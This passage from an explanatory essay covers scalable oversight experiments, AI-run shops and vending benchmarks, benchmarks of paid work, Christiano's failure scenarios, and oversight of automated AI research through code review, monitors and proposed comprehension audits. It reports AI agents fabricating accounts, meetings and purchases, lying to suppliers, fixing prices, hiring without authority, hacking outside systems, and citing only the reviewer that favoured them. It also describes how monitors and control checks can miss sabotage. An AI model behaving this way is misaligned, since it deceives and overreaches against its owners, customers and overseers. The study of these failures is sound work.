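"Success" here means that the overseer wins the game at every step of a chain. Engels and colleagues assume that a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and supervises a stronger one, until the chain reaches the target. They tried chains of 1 to 20 steps and reported the chance of success for the best length.

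Whether a chain helps depends on whom the game favours. The table below applies their formula to two invented games with a total gap of 400 points, in which a point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both sides:

| Steps in the chain | Game that favours neither side | Game that favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

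In the even game, each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed 5.8% of the time. In the favourable game, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so covering the gap in two steps works better than covering it in one. But four steps do worse than two, because there are more chances to fail.

Three of the four measured results are close to the plain Elo figure of 9%, but this is largely a coincidence, so it is weak evidence that oversight methods add almost nothing. The 9% applies when the overseer is 400 points behind in the game itself, whereas the results refer to a gap in general rating. In Wargames, for instance, the opponents hardly improved as their general ability increased. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other results, but only slightly above the 50% a judge would score by tossing a coin.

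The 400-point results are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, and Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines beyond it on the assumption that neither side would reach a plateau. Many of the planted faults in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person. Stronger models more often produced faults that worked, but they didn't hide them any better. Recchia and colleagues point out that the stronger judges in Debate may simply have known more of the answers. The study offers a useful way to estimate how oversight fails, but only weak evidence that supervision of a superhuman system would fail nine times in ten.

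### Questions to which nobody has the answer

Nearly all these experiments used questions with an answer key, because the researchers needed one to count the judges' mistakes. But a superhuman system would be most valuable on questions that have no answer key.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show that a partial key can be enough. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Suppose a question has *K* options and a specialist rules out one of the wrong ones, chosen at random. A system that knows the answer always avoids that option. A system that is wrong avoids it by luck with a chance of (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

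$$A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

If a specialist rules out one wrong option on each four-option question, a system that avoids that option 90% of the time is right on about 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the questions. This method needs nearly four times as many questions as an ordinary answer key to reach the same precision. It estimates average accuracy but doesn't show which answers are wrong. It also requires a list of options that includes the right one, and specialists who can reliably reject the others.

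Nobody could do that for a new theory of ageing or a plan for reorganising a bank. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that AI's advantage will probably come less from faster computation than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. In the experiments with hidden stories, a quotation could settle a dispute, but a fact that only the AI has learned has no text to quote. Researchers could still record how confident the judges were and how often they agreed, but Recchia's freelancers became more confident in wrong answers too.

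Researchers can test a method on questions with known answers and hope that it works as well on questions without them. This requires the judges to make the same kinds of mistakes on both, and the system to behave the same way when nobody can check its answers. A good score on the questions with known answers is no evidence for either assumption. Sometimes the answer can be found another way, such as through a clinical trial or, in mathematics, a proof checker. But a bank that follows an AI system's plan will never find out how it would have done with a different plan.

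## AI agents that run a shop, and the step to running a company

A shop's account balance shows every week whether it made money. This makes performance easy to measure, even for someone who doesn't understand how the shopkeeper makes decisions. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, used this measure in Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

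### Project Vend

The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. An agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

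Claudius lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. Its biggest loss came from selling a batch of the cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount even though they were nearly all of its customers. After an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end discount codes but brought them back within days.

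For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It invented a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, then promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It finally explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting that had never happened. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

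The shop did much better in phase two. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, and Claudius also had machines in New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. But customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so we can't tell from the improvement how much better the newer models were at running a shop.

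Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money, so counting only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, Cash reported $2,649.20 of sales against a target of $15,000 and calculated the shortfall as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

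The agents still needed people to catch their mistakes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids it. Claudius also offered another employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. It had to check with a person before each purchase. Wall Street Journal reporters did more damage when they tested the system in their own office. The agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

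By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, had said he didn't think people could run the office vending machine much better. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him but doesn't give the machine's accounts. The article also describes a newer agent, Vendo, which about 25 journalists at Fortune asked to buy supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, just in time.

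### Vending-Bench and the spread between runs

One shop can do well by luck. Andon Labs also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model can run the same business several times. In the original version, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model $500 and charged it $2 a day. The model ordered goods by email, set prices and collected the takings. The scores below are net worth at the end, averaged over five runs for each model:

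| Player | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | |

Claude beat the person by a wide margin on average, but its worst run would make it a risky hire. It ended that run with less than it started with, while its other four runs averaged about $2,650. Models often went wrong by assuming that an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then failed to recover. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that it was still paying the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

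Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the final bank balance, again averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 turned the initial $500 into just over $8,000, and in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached $11,181.87, the highest score at the time, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much. This figure is calculated rather than measured from human play, but it is hard to reconcile with Petersson's remark that people could hardly do better. The published average also doesn't show whether Opus 5, like its predecessor in 2025, sometimes loses money.

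In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines and can email one another. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 $11,182 in the Arena, but that is its score from running alone.) The models began to coordinate their prices, and Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

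Claude Fable 5 had behaved in much the same way in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote, and that it fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 had been more honest but had earned less than earlier models. Results from two models are too few to show that honesty generally reduces earnings, but they do show that the bank balance can rise while the behaviour gets worse, and that someone has to read the emails to notice.

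### A shop with staff, and a café without a stove

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and the job of making a profit, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the stock, found painters, and interviewed and hired the staff. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but its owners said this was unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

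The owners were right. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report by the news site SFGate that the $100,000 was down to $60,000 five months later. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, so if Luna's account pays the rent, that explains nearly all of the $40,000 drop. Luna had calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. SFGate's reporter was the only customer when he walked in on a sunny weekday afternoon. A good human shopkeeper might also have struggled with those costs, but nobody opened a second shop under a human manager for comparison.

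Luna's mistakes resembled Claudius's. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and it scheduled staff so badly that the shop closed for three days. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. It then suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) notes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

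Accounts differ on how much of these businesses the agents run. Petersson says the businesses have no human decision-makers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists orders and rota changes that no person approved beforehand, and claims that the shop's failure would be Luna's own. People were more involved in the dismissal of an employee who came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna recommended dismissal only then, and that people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

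The documented cases are office machines that now mostly avoid losses, and a shop that has lost money while people handled the hardest decisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in the outcome. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page advertises organisations "without humans in the loop", and in September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* page advertises something similar from a single prompt but gives no results.

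### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

A company also does work that a shop doesn't, such as drawing up contracts, designing products and preparing accounts. Two benchmarks from late 2025 tested AI on paid work of this kind and got very different results. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, has 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete.

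| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | report, spreadsheet, slides | 3D model, video, building plan, game |
| Average time for a person | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which of two unlabelled results is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this as at least as good as the freelancer's? |
| GPT-5's score | 38.8% (wins and ties) | 1.7% |
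| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |

Both tests compare the AI's product with a professional's, so most of the gap comes from differences in the work rather than from a stricter standard. A language model can write a report directly, but to finish an animated advertisement it has to use several programs, watch the result and notice if the sound is late. The freelance projects also take longer, so there are more chances for a file to break, and one broken file can make a client refuse the whole job. On GDPval, a flawed report still wins if the professional's is worse. The judges' taste also matters, since two GDPval judges agreed only 71% of the time.

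These launch scores are old. OpenAI reported 83.0% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and the best models have presumably improved on freelance projects too. Neither test comes close to measuring whether an AI could run a firm, because each task starts with a written brief and ends when the AI hands in its work. The scores also treat all failures alike, although a company can survive many clumsy slides and perhaps only one catastrophic mistake. OpenAI's graders called about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

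### What running a company would add

A vending machine corrects its owner quickly. If the price is wrong, the drinks don't sell, and the agent can change it tomorrow. A company that builds a factory or develops a drug may wait ten years to learn whether the decision was good, and by then it has made a hundred others that depend on it. A simulated year of vending is long, but it is mostly a string of short jobs, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can carry out a plan of that length. (Time horizons don't show it either, as METR's longest tasks take weeks at most.)

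Staff make a manager's job harder because they have to agree to do what the manager asks. One clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores Luna's request to check something in the back, because that would leave nobody watching the shop. He is probably right, and a good manager would learn from that. An AI manager with ten thousand employees would have to find out which of them ignore its requests for good reasons.

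Companies also have to obey the law when nobody is there to point out which laws apply, such as the Onion Futures Act. Andon Labs signed the lease for Andon Market and formally employs the workers, so it can be held legally responsible. A worker with a grievance, for example, can sue it. If agents made all the decisions at a large firm, a court could still fine the firm, but it might find no person who had intended the offence or could have prevented it.

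The agents in the Arena were competing for only a few thousand dollars, yet they began fixing prices within a simulated year. Competition also discourages human review, because a firm that waits for people to check every decision will lose business to one that doesn't, at least until something goes badly wrong.

Finally, owners want things that don't appear in the accounts. They may want the firm to treat its customers honestly, keep its workers safe and stay within the spirit of the law. Luna's owners gave it one goal, to make a profit, which is easy to check. If they had asked it to be a good neighbour, somebody would have had to decide how to judge whether it was one.

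### Christiano's argument about good figures

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, based an argument about the future of AI on this difference. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that it is easier to train a system towards something you can measure. A police force, for example, can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. While the force is not very good at either, the number is a decent guide to how much crime there is. As the force gets better at lowering the number by any available means, the number becomes a worse guide.

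He expects the same of companies. Profit is a fair measure of value to customers as long as the easiest way to make it is to sell them something they want. A much more capable firm might find it easier to manipulate its customers and win over its regulators. People would notice some of this and add measures such as complaint rates or safety scores, which would help until the AI systems learned to manipulate those too. Shareholders would grow richer on paper, but when they tried to use the money to change something, AI advisers would persuade them that it had worked even if it hadn't.

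This part of the argument doesn't require any AI to want power, though the second half of the post is about systems that do. It is unsettling because it also doesn't require anyone to take control away from people at any point. The figures look good at every stage, and the alternatives look worse.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes the same scenario in the form of a history. AI systems build factories and run firms that no person understands in detail, and their developers train them to produce results that people will approve of later. Early on, some of the systems cheat and developers correct the training, but this fixes only the cheating that people find. Other AI systems take over much of the checking, and firms and countries that slow down fall behind. In the end, the cameras and reports show a world in good order, whatever is really happening. Christiano presents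 this as worse than he expects.

Seymour Cash is a small example of the mechanism. Anthropic wanted the shop to stop giving money away, and discounts fell, but the shop gave the money away as refunds instead. The effect of RLHF on hasty evaluators is a better example, because Anthropic caught the refunds when somebody checked the rest of the ledger, and the argument assumes that nobody can do that any more.

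### Owners already oversee firms they don't understand

For centuries, people have owned companies whose work they couldn't check themselves. A shareholder in an airline can't service a jet engine, and a pension fund may own parts of three thousand firms without knowing what most of them make. This works because owners don't need to follow each decision. They need evidence about the results from sources other than the managers, so auditors write to the company's bank, courts can demand documents, and customers can leave.

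This is a strong reply because it explains why failing to understand an AI-run firm isn't a disaster by itself, and it fits some of the worst cases of deception. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. According to the Financial Times, its auditor had for years relied on documents from third parties instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. The fraud was elaborate, but asking the bank would have exposed it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software recognised the test and cleaned up the exhaust. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road, which Volkswagen hadn't prepared for.

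But the institutions in the reply rely heavily on people inside the firm. In the 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 43% of frauds came to light through tips, more than half of them from employees, and 3% through external auditors. Most of these cases were staff stealing from their employers, so the shares may differ when managers deceive owners. Still, a large human fraud needs accomplices, and each of them can lose their nerve, fall out with the boss or talk to a journalist. A firm run by copies of one model would have few or no such people. Even with them, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light.

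AI auditors might fill the gap, because they could read every email a firm sends, which no human auditor can. That would be an improvement on today, but the choice of AI matters a great deal. Anthropic found that Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots, as you would expect of a manager built on the same model. An auditor from another company might do better. In the Arena, however, models from different companies also made agreements with each other, though it is reassuring that Sol broke its agreement almost at once.

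I think the reply holds for money but not for much of the rest. An AI-run firm would find it hard to fake its bank balance if its owners check with the bank. It is harder to check whether a firm treats its customers fairly, even when humans run it. Auditors have never been able to do this fully, and Christiano worries that much more capable managers would make it harder still.

### Cash, stock and complaints

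In a shop, the owner can check the cash by comparing the agent's records with the bank statement. Once the first payment went missing, this would have exposed the account that Claudius invented. The check keeps working better than any other as a business grows, because a bank can confirm a balance of $10 billion as easily as one of $10,000. But it shows only how much money the business has, and a large firm's value depends mostly on its future earnings, which the AI would be estimating itself.

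Stock is easy to check while it fits in a fridge. Anyone who opened Vendo's boxes could see which purchases it had made up. A company with 100,000 items or contracts has to rely on samples. If 1% of them are false, a random sample of 300 will include at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

So sampling works well for finding common errors, even when there is too much to read. But if only one contract in the 100,000 could ruin the firm, the same sample has a 0.3% chance of including it. The auditor also has to recognise a bad contract on reading it, and a half-finished drug or a new chip design is harder to judge than a box of candles. More auditors could check more of the work, but that wouldn't make it easier to judge.

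Customer complaints are the check that weakens most when an agent goes from running a shop to running a company. A shop's customer can tell when a drink is warm, or when she asks for an Olipop, a brand of soda, and hears that Luna doesn't sell lollipops. But many of the people a company harms can't tell that it harmed them. A patient doesn't know how she would have felt on a different drug. Someone who buys a drink from a price cartel pays a little more but doesn't know to complain, because he never saw the lower price.

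## AI research at the laboratories and who reviews it

AI companies now use their own models for much of the research and programming that goes into the next models. Agents write training code, run experiments and analyse the results. A fault in the training code can end up in the finished model, where people may not notice it and can remove it only by retraining the model.

### How much the companies have automated

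Anthropic uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI to rate Claude's part in the company's AI research and development. At level 0 people work without AI, and at level 5 an AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 3 ("collaborates") as the AI doing large parts of a task under close direction, and level 4 ("leads") as the AI doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and worked at level 3 or higher on more than 90%. It did not reach level 5 in any area.

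Anthropic had its own models produce the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk in this approach and the lack of a standard method. Still, the index improves on earlier evidence. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because the model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

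OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

Neither measure shows whether the people involved understood the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a supervisor at Anthropic's level 4 must approve the output but doesn't have to understand it. Someone at OpenAI can likewise tell an agent to try again just because a result looks wrong.

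It is also hard to get from a share of the work to a gain in speed. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If Claude took no time to do the 26% of the work that it leads, and all other work went no faster, research would speed up by about 35% (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's outside review found a near doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, and that METR thinks AI probably caused most of it. That is a bigger change than 35%, so the work on which Claude only collaborates must also matter. If AI made 90% of the work twice as fast, research would go about 1.8 times as fast.

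This is only a rough check, because METR measured how fast the models improved, not how fast people worked. METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints.

### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

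The companies' figures cover work that their own staff chose to give to an AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from outside the companies. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. An agent received each paper's main question without the paper, and the paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, marked the answer as conference reviewers would.

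One question was how to describe and control the personas, or characters, that a language model takes on. The other was how to detect when a model's input tables have changed in a way that could make its predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, rented processors, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken software on the rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People had to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, and they extended the deadline and asked for more readable drafts.

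The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Both agents started with sensible ideas, close to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal signals don't help detect changed data. The reviewer called this conclusion a huge leap from a few failures. Both agents spent less than half of their money.

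An AI reviewer read each of the agents' drafts and accepted none of them. It raised many of the objections that the human markers later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. A repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The markers knew that an AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the team that ran the test were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The original researchers also had far more time and computing power than the agents. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results are evidence about the agents of mid-2026 and may already understate what those in use by the end of the year can do.

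Sending AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers would give a larger but not very reliable sample. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 would be accepted 88% of the time.

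Agents do much better when the goal is fixed in advance. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that work on making models behave as intended, fixed all ten target failures. Kirgis and colleagues also list an "Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher", a system in which parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. A program scored the resulting models, and the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. With a score to raise, an agent can try something, check the result and try again. Nobody could give the persona agent such a score, because part of its job was to decide what would count as an answer.

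So the companies' figures are compatible with the two rejections. When Claude "leads", a person has already chosen the problem and can correct Claude along the way, and the agents failed at choosing problems and correcting their own course.

### More code, fewer comments

Programmers normally check each other's work before adding it to shared software. On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, a programmer submits a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it and can comment on particular lines. AI has greatly increased the amount of code to review. He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and found that their output doubled. If reviewers have no more time than before, each line gets half as much attention.

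Bodkin and colleagues measured how code review changed in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the nine months to June 2026. They recognised AI-assisted changes by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests had such a trace, though the real share is higher because many tools leave none. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

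The table leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The lines and comments per change follow from the paper's monthly figures.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
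| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

People still review most changes, and they write nearly as many comments on each as they used to. But the changes are much longer, so comments per line have fallen by more than half. People wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, on nearly five times as many lines. The later figures cover more projects, but comments per line fell by a similar amount in the 332 projects active throughout.

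The bulk accounts are more worrying. Bodkin and colleagues counted 42 accounts with at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter. These accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the share of their changes that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. Some of these accounts may not use AI, and the fall in review was much smaller among projects active throughout the period.

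Comments are only a rough sign of how carefully people review code. Reviewers may read carefully and find nothing to say, or discuss a change elsewhere. The line counts also include automatically generated files, and public projects may differ from private ones at leading companies. Still, people are unlikely to be reading five times as much code as carefully as before, and some researchers at the companies say they aren't.

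Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier, but now had to ask another copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first had produced. An Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and they have no idea why. Bodkin and colleagues collected these remarks and don't claim that they are typical.

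### Too much to read, or too hard?

Review fails here mostly because there is too much work to check. People wrote this kind of software themselves a few years ago, and a competent programmer could still follow most changes of 772 lines in an afternoon. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, which comes to about 5 million agent-hours a week. Anthropic would need about 12,600 full-time reviewers to spend one hour reading for every ten hours of agent work.

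Amdahl's law also explains why companies are tempted to review less. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If an AI writes it in half an hour, the total falls from ten hours to two and a half, and review grows from 20% of the total to 80%. Speeding up the AI further could save at most half an hour, while halving the review time would save an hour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

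Research would become too difficult to review when a reviewer with a free week still couldn't tell whether an experiment supported its conclusion. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' test hadn't reached that point, since they could see that the papers were bad and explain why. But the method needs experts who know the exact question and can spend days on a review, so the test included only two papers.

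This kind of failure has affected the models themselves from the start. A researcher can read every line of the training code and still not know why the finished model behaves as it does, because nobody can yet work that out from its parameters. People test the model's behaviour instead, using software that agents increasingly write.

When AI produces more work than people can review, the work can also become too difficult for them to review. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who didn't use AI, and they weren't significantly faster on average. A team that has left its code to agents for two years may no longer understand it well enough for extra reviewing time to help much.

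### Letting AI do the reviewing

The obvious remedy is to have AI check AI, since a program can read as fast as the agents write. At Anthropic, one monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it blocked one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

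Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The system sends 50 of these to people, or roughly one in every one or two million. That may be enough if the automated review nearly always ranks the worst cases highest. The published counts don't show whether 50 is enough, because they include only the cases the monitors caught.

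In September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a start-up (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

A company can estimate what its monitors miss by planting faults. In a method called oversight red-teaming, staff tell an agent to sabotage an experiment and see whether the usual checks catch it. Because they know what the agent did, they can tell what the checks missed. But an agent told to sabotage an experiment may do it differently from one that does so unprompted.

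Reviewers built on similar models may also share the blind spots of the agents they check, as Claudius's manager did in Anthropic's shop. The AI reviewers' steady rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' test don't show that they can tell good papers from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. The agents also had a choice of reviewers. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports although other reviewers disagreed.

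Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that somebody has to understand the monitors, which are also software. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that companies would be safer without the monitors, because people couldn't read those millions of transcripts themselves.

### Counting how closely people look

Companies could also track and publish how much attention people give to agents' work. Anthropic already publishes its blocking and flagging rates. It has also reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July, and 12% of the part that AI was driving. Bodkin and colleagues suggest measures closer to human understanding, such as how specific people's instructions to agents are, how long they spend inspecting the output, and whether the documentation matches what the code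 does.

Such figures could give early warning if a team's output tripled while its reviewing time stayed flat. But no one knows what level is too low, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what value it would slow down. The figures would also become less informative if managers started to reward reviewers for them. A reviewer who needs more comments can ask for a variable to be renamed in every file, which adds to the count without helping anyone understand the software.

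### Making people explain their work unaided

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, which tests understanding directly, much like the oral examination for a doctorate. Outside auditors with expert qualifications pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes and question them about the work. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

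At least one person has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect of the work. The staff must have in-depth knowledge of the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for their decisions, and be reasonably familiar with the results. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can. If they fail, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap. After repeated failures, it may also withdraw earlier releases.

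The paper, which Claude Fable drafted and people edited, gives an invented example of what an audit might find. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically passes the best to other teams. A person has reviewed every change to the program. The team's leader explains the design well, and when an auditor asks what happens if a training run stops early, he says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks and finds that the program gives such runs the median score of the others. A run that broke down could therefore have outranked runs that finished, and nobody at the meeting knows whether one has.

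A few random audits would be enough to reveal that staff no longer understood much of their work. If they couldn't explain a quarter of it, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one case they couldn't explain. If they couldn't explain one-twentieth, the same chance would require 90 audits. But random audits would almost certainly miss a single disastrous case, so they couldn't replace monitors.

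People can also understand their work and still be wrong. In the paper's other example, an engineer discards an odd test result for a poor reason, admits when questioned that the reason was poor, and passes. Bodkin and colleagues chose this rule so that staff would have no reason to hide mistakes. The rule keeps the test clear, but a company could pass every audit and still train a model based on a bad experiment.

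Nobody has tried a comprehension audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the company's time, not counting the auditors' initial training. The pilot would be cheap for a leading AI company, but people with the right skills are scarce, and many already work for the companies they would be auditing.

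Staff might also cram before the meeting, which is why the notice is short. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access might be too lenient with it. Competition is probably the most serious obstacle, as it is to human review in general. A legal requirement on every company would reduce this problem, at least within one country. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices with access similar to an employee's, but neither has agreed to let them test whether its staff understand what they approve.

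## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

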